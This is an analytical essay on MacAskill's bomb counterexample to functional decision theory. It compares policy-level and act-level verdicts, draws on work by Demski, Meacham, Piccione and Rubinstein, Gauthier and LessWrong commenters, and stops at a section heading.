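Forecasts of this kind are common in decision theory. *Perfect Predictor*, a page on the Alignment Forum, notes that it can be unclear what a perfect predictor is predicting, and gives Parfit's Hitchhiker as an example. In that problem, a driver will rescue someone dying in the desert only if he forecasts that the person will pay him once they reach the town. If he forecasts a refusal, the person never reaches the town to make the choice, so the forecast can only be about what the person would have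 done there.

The argument about the note does not, however, show that the simulated agent saw a bomb. A predictor who shows the simulated agent an empty box is also forecasting a choice in a scene that may never occur. If the simulated agent takes Right, the predictor can plant the bomb and leave a true and informative note saying so. The decision theorist's example of a suitable predictor is one who models the agent in the presence of the note and leaves both note and bomb only if the agent would take Right. His argument allows this predictor, but it also allows the one who shows the simulated agent an empty box.

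### Which reading does the policy defence need?

The defence of Left needs a predictor whose forecast depends on how the agent would respond to a bomb, because otherwise being willing to take the bomb box cannot make a bomb less likely. A predictor who simulates the agent seeing a bomb meets this condition. A predictor of actual choices meets it if she sometimes forecasts Right for agents who would make either forecast come true. Some defenders add that if the simulated agent sees a bomb, the agent at the boxes cannot tell whether she is the simulated one, but the cost calculation does not use this idea.

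Suppose an agent isn't sure whether the simulated agent saw a bomb or an empty box, and let r be the probability, before she looks, that it saw a bomb. A Left-taker's expected cost is εD in either case. A Right-taker's is about 100r, since she pays almost nothing if the simulated agent saw an empty box. With the original numbers, the Left-taker's policy is better if r is greater than about 10⁻¹⁹, so it is better even if the agent thinks it very unlikely that the simulated agent saw a bomb.

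The ambiguity therefore helps critics of FDT less than it first appears. Right is justified ex ante only if the agent is almost certain that the simulated agent saw an empty box. But this result depends on the predictor's extraordinary accuracy. If she is wrong once in a million times and D is $10 million, a Left-taker's expected cost is $10, and r must be greater than about 10% for Left to be better ex ante.

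The agent could learn which simulation the predictor uses by finding out what happened to earlier players. Most people would presumably take Left if it were empty and Right if it held a bomb. If the predictor simulated agents who saw a bomb, nearly all of these people would have found a bomb and paid $100. If it simulated agents who saw an empty box, nearly all of them would have found Left empty. Its forecasts would be equally accurate in both cases, because these people take Right when the bomb shows that it predicted Right, and Left when the empty box shows that it predicted Left. The error rate of 10⁻²⁴ is therefore little evidence about which simulation it uses.

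Seeing the bomb also gives a Right-taker very strong evidence that the simulated agent saw one. She almost always sees a bomb if the simulated agent did, and almost never does if the simulated agent saw an empty box. A Left-taker learns nothing about what the simulated agent saw, because she sees a bomb once in a trillion trillion runs either way.

MacAskill's objection to FDT and the defense of Left both require that the predictor simulated the agent seeing the bomb. If the simulated agent saw an empty box, FDT tells the real agent to take Right and pay the $100, so the case is not a counterexample. If the simulated agent saw the bomb, FDT recommends Left, but an agent who would take Left almost never sees a bomb.

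## Why do the verdicts before and after seeing the bomb differ?

If the simulated agent saw a bomb, Left is the better policy before the agent looks, and Right is the better act once she has seen the bomb. The verdicts differ because her policy affects how likely she is to see a bomb at all. Such a change is unusual. Someone who plans in the morning to take an umbrella if it rains still wants to take it when the rain starts.

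### Why planning ahead usually agrees with deciding on the spot

Suppose that an agent will observe something, x, and then act. A policy π assigns an act π(x) to each observation she might make. Let P(x) be the chance that she observes x, and U(x, a) the expected utility of doing a after observing x. The expected utility of the policy is a sum over the possible observations:

EU(π) = Σₓ P(x) · U(x, π(x)).

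Now suppose that P(x) is the same for every policy, and that U(x, a) depends only on x and a. Changing the policy's act for one observation then changes only one term of the sum, so the sum is largest when each term is as large as it can be. Since P(x) is fixed and positive, the term for x is largest when the agent picks the act with the highest U(x, a). The best policy therefore picks, for each x, the act she would choose if she made no plan and waited to see x.

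Both assumptions are needed. In one example, a predictor tosses a fair coin and pays the agent after heads only if she would have handed over money after tails. Her policy doesn't affect the coin, but her payoff after heads depends on what she would do after tails, so she can't work out her response to tails without also considering heads.

MacAskill overlooks the agreement between plans and later choices in one of his objections to prior-optimality. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* he imagines choosing between an avocado sandwich and a hummus sandwich. His prior was that he prefers avocado, but he has since tasted both and found evidence that he prefers hummus. He says that avocado is the better choice by the prior and that FDT, as he understood it, would agree, although he should obviously eat the hummus.

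Demski replied in a comment on the essay that the best policy, judged by the prior, is to take whichever sandwich one likes. Suppose the prior chance of preferring avocado was 70%, and that the preferred sandwich is worth 1 and the other 0. Always taking avocado has an expected value of 0.7, always taking hummus has 0.3, and taking whichever sandwich one learns one prefers has 1. So even judged by the prior, someone who has found out that he prefers hummus should take it. MacAskill compared only policies that ignore the tasting. He makes the same mistake about FDT, in which the observation is one of the inputs to the decision procedure.

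In *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010), the philosopher Christopher Meacham answers a similar worry about his own theory, which also ranks strategies by the agent's initial beliefs. He explains that these strategies are rules for responding to whatever the agent comes to believe, so what she has learned still affects what she does.

Demski accepted that choosing the best policy is not always equivalent to updating on the evidence, and he gave the bomb case and the transparent Newcomb problem as exceptions. Judging by the prior still takes evidence into account, and it gives a different answer from updating only when one of the two assumptions in the proof fails.

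### How the predictor breaks the agreement

In the bomb case, the probability P(x) of seeing a bomb depends on the policy. It is ε for a Left-taker and 1 − ε for a Right-taker. Multiplying it by the cost of the choice gives expected costs of εD and 100(1 − ε), respectively.

With D at $10 million, an agent who switches from being a Right-taker to being a Left-taker makes her loss on seeing a bomb 100,000 times larger, but her chance of seeing one about 10²⁴ times smaller. She should count both changes before she looks, but once she has seen the bomb, only the size of the loss is still undetermined.

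Updating on the bomb means dividing each policy's overall expected cost by its chance of meeting a bomb. The Left-taker's 10⁻¹⁷ dollars is divided by 10⁻²⁴, which gives $10 million, while the Right-taker's $100 is divided by a number very close to 1. The order of the two policies reverses because these chances are so different. If they were equal, the division would leave the order unchanged.

Suppose instead that someone planted the bomb at random with probability q, without predicting the choice. The Left-taker's expected cost would be qD and the Right-taker's 100q, so Right would be better both before and after looking, for any q. The same holds if a predictor simulates the agent facing an empty box.

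A table of policies and possible states of the world also shows the reversal. There are two natural ways to list the states.

| Policy | Loss if Left holds a bomb | Loss if Left is empty | Loss if the forecast is right | Loss if the forecast is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-taker | D | 0 | 0 | D |
| Right-taker | $100 | 0 | $100 | 0 |

If the states are "bomb" and "empty", the Right-taker never does worse than the Left-taker. If the states are instead "right forecast" and "wrong forecast", the Right-taker does better when the forecast is wrong, but the Left-taker does better when it is right, which is much more likely.

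In Leonard Savage's standard theory, states must be independent of what the agent chooses. When she is choosing a policy, "bomb" is not an acceptable state, because her policy affects its probability. Whether the forecast is right or wrong is an acceptable state, because the error rate is the same for both policies. Once she sees the bomb, "bomb" becomes an acceptable state, because the bomb is there whichever box she takes, but whether the forecast was wrong now depends on her choice. Demski claims that Savage's framework supports FDT's recommendation if the problem is stated in terms of the prior. He is right about the choice between policies, but the framework doesn't determine whether the agent is choosing a policy or an act.

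### Three moments of choice

"Independent" can itself mean several things, and CDT, EDT and FDT differ over which kind of dependence matters. Their advice therefore changes at different moments. Suppose that at each moment the agent can bind herself to a choice, and that the predictor forecasts correctly, apart from her tiny error rate, for agents who bind themselves too. Meacham describes binding as an extra option that leads directly to the outcome of following a plan, so it needs no willpower later. With the original numbers, the three theories give this advice about what to do if there is a bomb in Left:

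| Moment | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the prediction | Left | Left | Left |
| After the prediction, before looking | Right (if she must name one box unseen, it depends on how likely she thinks the bomb is) | Left | Left |
| After reading the note | Right | Right | Left |

Before the prediction, a CDT agent can cause the predictor to forecast Left by binding herself to take Left at the bomb. She does so because her expected loss, εD, is smaller than the 100(1 − ε) she would expect to lose by binding herself to Right. After the prediction, she can no longer influence the boxes, so the probability p that there is a bomb is fixed. Binding herself to take Left at the bomb then has an expected loss of pD, compared with 100p for Right, so she prefers Right for any p above zero.

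The advice to her depends on p only if she has to pick a box without seeing inside. Left then costs pD on average and Right costs $100, so Left is better if p is below 100/D, or one in 100,000 with D at $10 million. If the predictor was forecasting this choice, expecting to take a box gives her a reason to take it. If she expects to take Left, she should think Left is almost certainly empty, which is a reason to take it. If she expects to take Right, she should think there is a bomb in Left, which is a reason to take Right. Meacham discusses a case with the opposite structure, in which a man must choose between two cities and Death is waiting in whichever one Death forecast he would choose. Any reason he has to think he will go to one city is a reason to go to the other.

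An EDT agent still commits to Left after the prediction, because committing is evidence that the predictor predicted Left. That reason disappears once she has seen the bomb. For an FDT agent, the prediction depends on the output of her decision procedure at all three moments, so FDT's recommendation never changes.

The agent in MacAskill's story may never have had the earliest of these opportunities, because her predictor is long dead and could have run the simulation before she was born. Meacham considers such a predictor in Newcomb's problem and concludes that a CDT agent who can bind herself would still take both boxes, since nothing she does can affect the forecast. In the transparent version, an EDT agent who can bind herself before seeing what is in the boxes would commit to leaving the $1,000 behind. If the bomb predictor made her prediction before the agent existed, EDT would still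 recommend that the agent bind herself to Left at the door, but CDT would never have recommended it.

Advice that changes from one moment to the next can cost the person following it money, even when nobody is in danger. Meacham reports a case from the philosopher Frank Arntzenius in which the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each game against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the bettor whether she will win it.

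| Policy | Told she will win | Told she will lose | Average per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always bet on the Yankees | 90% of games, gains $1 | 10% of games, loses $2 | +$0.70 |
| Always bet on the Red Sox | 10% of games, gains $2 | 90% of games, loses $1 | −$0.70 |

If an EDT agent hears that she will win, she prefers to bet on the Red Sox, because winning $2 is better than winning $1. If she hears that she will lose, she still prefers the Red Sox, because losing $1 is better than losing $2. She therefore always bets on the Red Sox and expects to lose $7 over ten games. Before hearing anything, she would have committed to betting on the Yankees. Her policy affects which announcement she hears, just as the bomb agent's policy affects whether she sees a bomb. The CDT agent does well here because she ignores the announcement and always bets on the Yankees.

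Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne suggested in 2004 that agents who do badly only because they cannot bind themselves are not irrational. Meacham objects that giving an agent the power to bind herself puts her in a different decision problem, with more options, so how well she would do with that power doesn't answer a complaint about what a theory advises when she lacks it. He proposes a "cohesive" rule that tells the agent to perform the act she would have bound herself to, judged by her initial beliefs and values. The evidential version of this rule tells her to leave the $1,000 behind in the transparent Newcomb problem and, by the same reasoning, to take Left in the bomb case. The causal version should tell her to take Right if the prediction was made before she existed. Agreeing to judge the choice in advance therefore doesn't settle the bomb case, because the verdict also depends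 on how far in advance it is judged and whether the forecast's dependence on the agent has to be causal.

### Plans in decision trees

Since at least the 1950s, economists have studied agents who want to abandon their own plans, usually with decision trees, diagrams that branch wherever the agent chooses or chance intervenes. Two principles are central to this work. *Dynamic consistency* means that when the agent reaches a point in the tree, she still prefers what she planned for that point. *Consequentialism* (not the moral theory of the same name) means that she decides at each point by what can still happen from there, ignoring the branches she has already missed.

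The economist Peter Hammond argued in 1988 that these principles together, with some technical conditions, require an agent to maximize expected utility. Anyone whose preferences violate expected utility theory would then have to give up one of the two principles.

The agent in the bomb case maximizes expected utility both before and after she looks, yet she cannot both keep to her plan and satisfy consequentialism. Hammond's result does not apply to her because it assumes that the probabilities at the chance points of a decision tree do not depend on the agent's plan, and the predictor violates that assumption. CDT and EDT agents keep consequentialism and abandon a plan they would have adopted before looking, while an FDT agent keeps the plan and gives up consequentialism. Guaranteed Payoffs is consequentialism applied to a point where no uncertainty remains.

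Demski describes the difference in terms of what counts as the same problem. If someone simply offered the agent a choice between a box with a bomb in it and a safe box for $100, CDT and EDT agents would treat this as the same decision as MacAskill's. An FDT agent would treat it as a completely different decision and would pay the $100.

Hammond's critics had already rejected consequentialism for other reasons. Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, argued that consequentialism begs the question against people whose preferences don't follow expected utility theory. A risk they have run still matters to them after it has failed to come about, so they shouldn't treat the missed branches as if they had never existed. In his best-known example, a mother has one treat and two children, and she prefers tossing a coin to giving the treat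 to either child. After the toss, consequentialism would have her toss again, since she still prefers a toss to giving the treat to the winner. She sensibly refuses, because the loser has already had a fair chance. Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, treat preferences for fairness like hers as raising the same questions about consistency over time as risk aversion.

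Machina's argument gives defenders of FDT a respectable precedent for taking missed branches into account, but it doesn't fit their case very well. The mother cares about the toss because it makes the outcome fairer. Burning to death is no better for the Left-taker just because she would probably have found an empty box. The missed branch matters in FDT because what she does when she sees the bomb also determines how likely that branch was.

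### An agent who cannot tell where she is

*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) offers a closer parallel. A driver has to leave a highway at the second exit to get home, which is worth 4. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0, and driving past both leads to a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and he can't remember whether he has already passed one. While planning in a bar, he sees that no fixed rule will get him home, since "always exit" would take him off at the first exit. So he plans to keep driving and expects a payoff of 1.

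When he reaches an exit, he thinks it is equally likely to be the first or the second. Leaving now has an expected value of 2, so he wants to change his plan, even though his preferences are the same and he always knew that he would reach an exit. The conflict remains even if he can toss coins to decide. The best plan he can make at the bar is to keep driving with probability 2/3 at each exit, which has an expected value of 4/3. At an exit, he would give a 60% chance to its being the first one, and would then prefer to keep driving with a probability of only 1/3. The only plan that he would not want to revise on the road is to keep driving with probability 4/9, which has an expected value of about 1.19 when judged at the bar.

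With perfect recall, an agent always remembers what she knew and did before. Piccione and Rubinstein cite the well-known result that a plan is then optimal at the start if and only if she never has reason to revise it. Battigalli (1997), responding to them, notes that most of the theory of such games assumes perfect recall and treats it as a requirement of rationality. But an agent can lack perfect recall without having a bad memory. Piccione and Rubinstein also mention an interpretation in which the decision maker is an organization that gives the same instructions to several agents, who act at different times.

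This interpretation suits the bomb case, where the simulated agent and the real one follow the same decision procedure. Chance has fixed probabilities in a standard tree, so it cannot represent a predictor who responds to the agent's policy. The tree must instead show the simulated choice as one made by the agent herself. If she cannot tell whether she is the simulated agent or the real one, the two choices belong to one *information set*, a group of points that she cannot distinguish and at which she must therefore follow the same rule. Left then has an expected cost of εD and Right 100(1 − ε), as before. This calculation needs no impossible supposition, which removes one of the main objections to FDT, at least for predictors who work by simulation.

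Piccione and Rubinstein also test plans in another way. They ask whether the driver at an exit would want to deviate if he assumed that he would stick to the plan at any other exit. They prove that an optimal plan always passes this test. In the bomb tree, both policies pass it:

- If the agent expects the other run to take Left, she is almost certainly the simulation, since a real Left-taker hardly ever sees a bomb. Switching to Right would make the predictor plant a bomb, and the real agent would take Left and die.
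- If she expects the other run to take Right, she is about equally likely to be the simulation or the real agent. Switching to Left would save $100 in the first case and kill her in the second, so with D at $10 million it would cost about $5 million on average, compared with $100 for staying with Right.

So if the agent treats the other run's choice as given, she can reasonably settle on either box. Only a comparison of whole policies favors Left. Both calculations assume that the simulated agent cares what happens to the real one. Piccione and Rubinstein call committing to the plan that is best at the outset "obviously the normative rule of behavior", though they say they have no firm view on how to resolve the driver's paradox.

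### Is Right the subgame-optimal choice?

Demski says that in a single-player tree, FDT recommends the optimal strategy, and CDT also requires the strategy to be subgame-optimal. A subgame is a part of the tree that one can treat as a complete problem. A subgame-optimal strategy is optimal in every subgame, including those it would probably never reach.

The claim about FDT is correct for the tree just described, but the claim about CDT is not. A subgame must begin at a point the agent can distinguish from all others, and it can't contain only part of an information set. The real agent's choice at the bomb shares an information set with the simulated choice, so no proper subgame begins there. None begins at the empty box either, because an agent who finds it empty can't tell whether the simulated agent took Left, or took Right and was misread. The only subgame is therefore the whole tree,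 and since taking Left at the bomb is optimal in the whole tree, it is also subgame-optimal.

Suppose the agent can tell that she is real. Her choice at the bomb still doesn't begin a subgame, because she doesn't know whether the predictor misread the simulation. But this no longer matters, since Left kills her and Right costs her $100 either way. Any rule that selects the best action given her beliefs at that point will select Right.

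The optimal strategy also changes if the agent can tell whether she is simulated. She then does best by taking Left when she is simulated and Right when she is real and sees a bomb. Her expected cost is 100ε, or 10⁻²² dollars, and the optimal strategy matches what she would choose after seeing the bomb. But the predictor would always be wrong about what she does when she sees a bomb, which contradicts the stated error rate.

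The verdicts before and after seeing the bomb conflict only if the real choice has to match the simulated one even though the agent knows which of them she is making. FDT's subjunctive dependence allows for this, but a standard decision tree can tie two choices together only by making the agent unable to tell them apart. Consequentialism therefore leads a CDT agent to take Right, since she disregards the simulation as a part of the tree she has already passed. Subgame-optimality does not require her to disregard it.

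## What is the argument for judging the choice before the bomb is seen?

A defender of Left has to do more than show that it belongs to the better policy. Once the agent sees the bomb, Right is the better act, so the defender must also explain why she should go on following the policy. The fullest explanation is in the comments that Demski wrote on MacAskill's essay. His argument runs as follows:

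1. A decision problem consists of the scene an agent faces and the odds that she would come to face it.
2. A choice is good if it belongs to the policy with the highest expected utility by those odds.
3. In the bomb case, that policy takes Left even when there is a bomb in it.
4. So taking Left is the good choice, even with the bomb in view.

Step 3 is arithmetic, and it holds if the simulated agent saw a bomb and the real agent values her life at less than about $10²⁶. Critics who accept those assumptions have to reject step 1 or step 2.

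### Prior-optimality

Demski calls the standard in step 2 prior-optimality. It grades a decision theory on a problem by the utility its followers can expect, according to the probabilities that define the problem. By this standard, CDT and EDT fail in the bomb case, because their followers can expect to lose $100, while FDT's followers can expect to lose almost nothing.

MacAskill found it striking that Yudkowsky and Soares never mention this criterion in their paper. Demski replied that they had concentrated on problems in which the agent is uncertain about logic or mathematics, where it is unclear what "expected utility by the prior" means. He regards FDT as a family of theories, and UDT as the one in which the criterion is clearest.

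Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, agreed with Demski in the same discussion that a decision should be judged by how well the agent does under the probability distribution that defines the problem. He added that FDT does badly only on a problem constructed by conditioning on a highly improbable event.

Shah is right about how MacAskill built the case, but its improbability doesn't make it a bad test. Someone struck by lightning should call a doctor, however unlikely the strike was. If taking Left is right, the reason must be that the agent's own policy made the bomb improbable, which is not true of the lightning.

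Demski suggests that a version of FDT could still accept Guaranteed Payoffs for problems that contain no uncertainty even in the prior. The bomb case has such uncertainty, because the problem specifies an error rate for the predictor.

### How would anyone put an agent in front of the bomb?

MacAskill's story begins with the bomb already in view, so Demski concedes that calculating from the prior can look like changing the problem. To justify calculating this way, he proposes that anyone who poses a problem should be able to specify a procedure that would reliably put agents in the situation it describes. He calls this procedure the problem's construction and judges agents by how well they handle all of it.

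The rule is somewhat persuasive in the bomb case. An experimenter who wants to watch a Left-taker face a bomb would need about 10²⁴ attempts if she relied on MacAskill's predictor. If she plants the bomb herself instead, its presence no longer depends on the agent's policy, and FDT recommends Right.

This holds for any construction. Let P_L be the chance that a Left-taker sees a bomb, and P_R the chance that a Right-taker does. Left is the better policy only if

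P_L × D < 100 × P_R.

If death costs $10 million, FDT recommends Left only when P_L, the probability that a Left-taker sees a bomb, is less than one in 100,000. MacAskill is right that FDT can tell an agent to walk knowingly to her death, but it does so only in cases where Left-takers almost never see a bomb.

If the predictor never made mistakes, the example wouldn't work, because a Left-taker could never face a bomb. Demski thinks it can count in a theory's favour that following it makes some bad situations impossible. But MacAskill's predictor does make mistakes, so a Left-taker will occasionally face the bomb, and a theory has to include a recommendation for that case.

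The construction rule supports step 1 of the argument but doesn't establish step 2. One could agree that every problem needs a construction and still judge each agent by what she does in the situation it puts her in. A card game needs rules for dealing, for example, but a player who has looked at her hand plays the cards she holds. Demski would answer that an ordinary dealer doesn't choose the cards by predicting how the player will play them. That answer relies on the predictor, not on the general idea that problems come with odds.

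### The gambler and the passengers

Demski compares a Left-taker who complains about the bomb to a gambler who loses a bet with trillion-trillion-to-one odds in his favour and then says the bet was a mistake. Similarly, Vaniver, a commenter who had edited *Cheating Death in Damascus*, compares criticizing the Left-taker to calling the passengers of a crashed plane morons for boarding it.

Both analogies rest on the sound principle that a good decision can turn out badly and that it is unfair to judge people by information they didn't have. Soares illustrated this in a later discussion on LessWrong with a player who must choose low, middle or high without knowing which of three equally likely games she is in.

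| Game | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowball | $5 | $4 | $0 |
| Highball | $0 | $4 | $5 |
| Extremeball | $5 | $4 | $5 |
| Average | $3.33 | $4 | $3.33 |

Middle is the best choice for a player who can't tell the games apart, although it is not the best choice in any one of them. Pointing out afterwards that she could have had $5 would not show that she chose badly.

The critics reply that the gambler and the passengers chose before they knew the result, while the agent at the boxes already knows it and can still choose. One critic on LessWrong accepted that Left would be a perfectly reasonable gamble if the boxes were closed and she found out about the bomb only after choosing, but the boxes are open. A passenger who knew that the plane would crash, and could still get off, would be foolish to stay on the grounds that flying is usually safe. Likewise, a player who has seen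 which of the three games she is in should never choose middle.

This reply seems to me to defeat the analogies as they stand. They are persuasive because of the principle that we should judge a decision by what the person knew when she made it. The bomb agent knows about the bomb when she decides, so the principle favours Right.

The defenders answer that the predictor decided whether to put a bomb in Left by forecasting what the agent would do on seeing one there. By contrast, nothing the passengers might do in the air could affect whether their plane was sound. One defender on LessWrong said that she makes the decision twice, once in the predictor's model, before there is a bomb, and once at the boxes.

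We can build this dependence into the plane analogy. Suppose that each passenger flies alone and can buy a parachute for $100 if the engine fails. A predictor sabotages the engine only if she forecasts that the passenger would buy the parachute, and she is wrong once in a trillion trillion times. Passengers who would refuse the parachute almost always land safely and keep their $100. The analogy now has the same structure as the bomb case, so anyone who thinks that the agent should take Right will also think that a passenger whose engine has failed should buy the parachute. The repaired analogy therefore gives the critic no new reason to change her mind.

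Soares went further than the other defenders. When a critic told him to assume that he sees the bomb, he replied that he would assume he sees no bomb, because taking Left makes it almost certain that he will never see one. The critic objected that Soares could call the scene very improbable but not impossible. I think the critic is right, because the error rate in MacAskill's story allows exactly this scene. Soares has explained why he doesn't expect to need advice about the bomb, but the rare person who takes Left and does see a bomb still needs advice.

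### A bet that only payers can collect on

Vaniver's other example is more useful, because it includes the dependence on the agent's choice from the start and nobody dies. A good predictor offers the agent a bet on a fair coin. If she calls it wrongly, she can pay $1 or back out. If she calls it correctly, she can demand $2, but the predictor pays only if he forecasts that she would have paid after losing. Nothing she does here will affect the rest of her life.

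| Policy | After a correct call | After a wrong call | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay after losing | gains $2 | loses $1 | +$0.50 |
| Back out after losing | gains nothing | loses nothing | $0 |

She calls heads and the coin lands tails. Under Guaranteed Payoffs, she should back out, since paying will certainly cost her $1 and bring her nothing. An FDT agent pays, because her readiness to pay here would have won her the $2 if the coin had landed heads. The table is for a predictor who is never wrong. If he errs with probability e, paying averages 0.5 − e dollars and backing out averages e, so paying is the better policy as long as he is right more than 75% of the time.

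Another commenter drew a parallel with an innocent person who refuses on principle to answer questions about crimes. Denying the crime would serve her slightly better, but if she stayed silent only when she was guilty, her silence would amount to a confession. She accepts a small disadvantage for the sake of a guilty version of herself who doesn't exist.

Many people who would never take the bomb box find it natural to pay the $1 in the coin bet, which may suggest that they reject Left because of the stakes. But the coin bet also differs in that the agent has agreed to it, and most of us think that people should pay their debts whatever decision theory recommends. In a version known as counterfactual mugging, the predictor appears only after the toss and explains that he would have given her money had the coin landed heads. She has agreed to nothing, and far fewer people are willing to pay.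 So people are probably willing to pay in the coin bet partly because they think they should keep their word.

Vaniver acknowledged that considering everything that depends on one's choice, rather than only its effects, needs a justification, and that the case for doing so had not been as compelling as one would like.

### Must a critic leave the hitchhiker's driver unpaid?

Some defenders argue that the critics can't reject the ex ante standard in the bomb case without also rejecting it in cases where they would rather keep it. Their main example is Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver will rescue her from the desert only if he predicts that she will pay him, say, $1,000 in town. Once in town, she is certain that she is safe either way and that paying would leave her $1,000 worse off, so Guaranteed Payoffs forbids paying. But an agent who follows Guaranteed Payoffs never gets to town. Several commenters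 on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* raised this objection, and one asked whether such an agent could make a credible promise at all.

A critic can accept the consequence and say the hitchhiker should not pay. MacAskill comes close to this, since he thinks it can be good to be the sort of person who pays even if paying is not the right act. The argument therefore works only against critics who think the hitchhiker should pay.

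One such critic in the LessWrong discussion said "Pay" in the hitchhiker case, and a defender called this inconsistent with taking Right. The critic replied that the hitchhiker has received her life and must give up something much smaller in return, while the bomb agent must give up her life and has received nothing. The defender answered that the two cases share the feature that matters, because in both the agent makes a sacrifice that can no longer affect whether she survives.

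The critic's distinction can be turned into a general rule. In the 1990s the philosopher David Gauthier argued that an agent should carry out a plan only if she still expects carrying it out to leave her better off than if she had never adopted it. On his view it is rational to keep a promise that has brought benefits, and irrational to carry out a threat that has failed to deter anyone. The table compares this rule with the other two standards.

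| Situation | Best policy ex ante | Best act from now on | Gauthier's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent Newcomb, both boxes full | Leave the $1,000 | Take both | Leave the $1,000 |
| Hitchhiker, safe in town | Pay | Refuse | Pay |
| Coin bet, after losing | Pay | Back out | Back out |
| Bomb in Left | Left | Right | Right |

Under this rule, the hitchhiker should pay, because she is alive as a result of being someone who pays. A Left-taker who sees the bomb need not take Left, because her policy has made her worse off than she would have been without it. A critic can therefore consistently pay the driver and take Right.

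A defender of Left will point out that an agent who follows the rule does worse on average than one who keeps to her policy whether she is lucky or unlucky. The predictors can forecast that the first agent will follow the rule, so she almost always finds a bomb in Left and pays $100, and she never collects on the coin bet. But this shows that the rule is wrong only if one already accepts that the ex ante average is the right measure, which is what step 2 claims.

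### Which prior counts?

If one accepts step 2, the agent still has to know which odds to use. Demski describes them in one place as the probabilities that define the decision problem and in another as the agent's own prior. These could easily differ in the bomb case. An agent who doubted the predictor beforehand could find that Left is the better policy by the odds that define the problem, but that Right is better by her own.

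Using the odds stipulated in the story makes the answer definite, but nobody supplies such odds outside a thought experiment. Demski acknowledges that UDT is hard to apply to realistic situations, and notes that many Bayesians already regard the probabilities in any problem as somewhat indeterminate.

Using the agent's own prior raises the question of how early that prior should be. The earlier it is, the more situations her policy can affect. MacAskill imagines a world where people burn followers of FDT at the stake, and a milder version shows how the choice of prior could matter in the bomb case. Suppose that, long before she meets the predictor, the agent gives herself a one-in-a-million chance of someday facing the bomb case, and the same chance of meeting an official who can read her character and who imposes a $1,000 fine on anyone who would take Left. On average, being a Left-taker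 saves her a hundredth of a cent in the bomb case and costs her a tenth of a cent in fines. Judged by this earlier prior, Right is the better policy.

Yudkowsky and Soares would exclude the official. They claim that FDT does best in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in the dilemma at hand, and the official punishes her for what she would do in a different one. MacAskill objects that they can't define this class precisely or say why it is the important one. Even if they could, the relevant prior would have to start where the problem starts, rather than include everything the agent believed at some earlier time, and someone would have to decide where that is. Vaniver says that an FDT agent should do well from the "natural" starting point, not from every possible one, but this label doesn't solve the problem of choosing the starting point.

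The verdict also depends on whose information we use. MacAskill considers a parent whose child faces Newcomb's problem, with a predictor who died long ago. A parent who doesn't know what is in the opaque box should hope that the child takes only that box, since this would be good evidence that it is full. A parent who has looked inside should hope that the child takes both, because she will then get $1,000 more whether or not the opaque box is full. (One commenter disagreed and would want the child to take one box in both cases.) Similarly, a friend of the bomb agent who knows only the set-up would hope to hear that she is a Left-taker, while a friend beside her who can see the bomb would hope she takes Right. Neither friend is making a mistake, and at the moment of choice the agent knows what the second friend knows.

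An agent may also have no prior odds to return to, because she had never thought about predictors until she read the note. *Open-minded updatelessness* studies agents like this, who become aware of possibilities they had never considered. It shows that, in general, such an agent can't guarantee both that she acts optimally ex ante and that she is never open to exploitation, and it favours ex ante optimality. But it takes the agent's prior in each state of awareness as given, so it leaves open how she should now work out what odds she would have given predictors had she considered them before reading the note.

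### An agent who was never in the earlier position

Suppose the predictor simulated the agent from a blueprint, then built her and switched her on in front of the open boxes. She has always known about the bomb. She has never made a plan or a promise, and she never had the nearly certain prospect of saving $100. Does it matter to her that Left was the better policy beforehand?

According to *Updateless decision theory*, a UDT agent behaves as if she had made every commitment she would have liked to make, without having to think of them all beforehand. UDT originally compared individual acts by their expected utility, calculated without updating on what the agent had observed. Dai later changed it to compare whole policies, because agents who picked each act separately sometimes failed to coordinate with themselves. Neither version requires that the agent was ever in a position to choose before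 she made the observation.

Elias Schmied gives a different reason for acting the same way in *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* (July 2026). He suggests that everyone should make a "great commitment" now to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to in advance. His first example is a blackmailer who, like the one in Yudkowsky and Soares, threatens only people he expects to pay. Someone who has already made the great commitment won't pay, so the blackmailer almost never threatens her. Schmied thinks making this commitment is good by definition. When his narrator faces the bomb, he reaches for the safe box but then takes Left because he can't betray his past self.

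This gives the narrator a reason that doesn't depend on imaginary odds, because he did commit himself and he values keeping that commitment. But the reason applies only to agents who made the commitment in time. The agent from the blueprint has no past self to be loyal to. Someone who first hears of the great commitment with a bomb in front of her would gain nothing by making it then, even though it would have been a good commitment to make earlier.

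One LessWrong commenter defended taking Left by comparing the ex ante standpoint to John Rawls's veil of ignorance, under which people choose principles of justice without knowing their own place in society. The comparison is open to Ronald Dworkin's objection from the 1970s that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all, so people aren't bound by something just because they would have agreed to it. Defenders of Rawls can answer that the veil is a way of being fair to other people, whose interests count whether or not anyone agreed to anything. This answer is harder to give in the bomb case, because the agents who benefit from the Left-taker's policy are versions of her who might have existed.

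A defender might instead argue that agents who change their minds can be open to a *diachronic Dutch book*, a series of deals, offered at different times, each of which the agent finds acceptable but which together are certain to cost her money. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* lists these among the usual objections to EDT agents who update on the fact that they find themselves in a particular situation. It traces these objections to a "pragmatist" view, on which beliefs are reasonable only if the agent acts on them and her acts meet the standards of decision theory.

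An EDT agent in the bomb case is vulnerable to something similar. Before she looks, a dealer offers her a lock for $1 that will hold her to Left. She buys it because she expects it to save her the $100 that Right costs. Then she sees the bomb, buys the key from the dealer for another $1, and takes Right. If the predictor foresaw the second offer and she didn't, he predicted that she would end up taking Right, so there is almost always a bomb. She pays $102 in total, but would have paid $100 if she had ignored the dealer.

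The loss is real, but an agent can suffer it only if she occupies both standpoints. Nobody could sell the lock to the agent from the blueprint. A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum also doubts such arguments in general, because they fault a pattern of choices across several situations without identifying anything that makes an option better or worse in the situation the agent is in. Even for the agent who bought the lock, $1 is a very good price for the key.

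### The selfish agent who made no commitment

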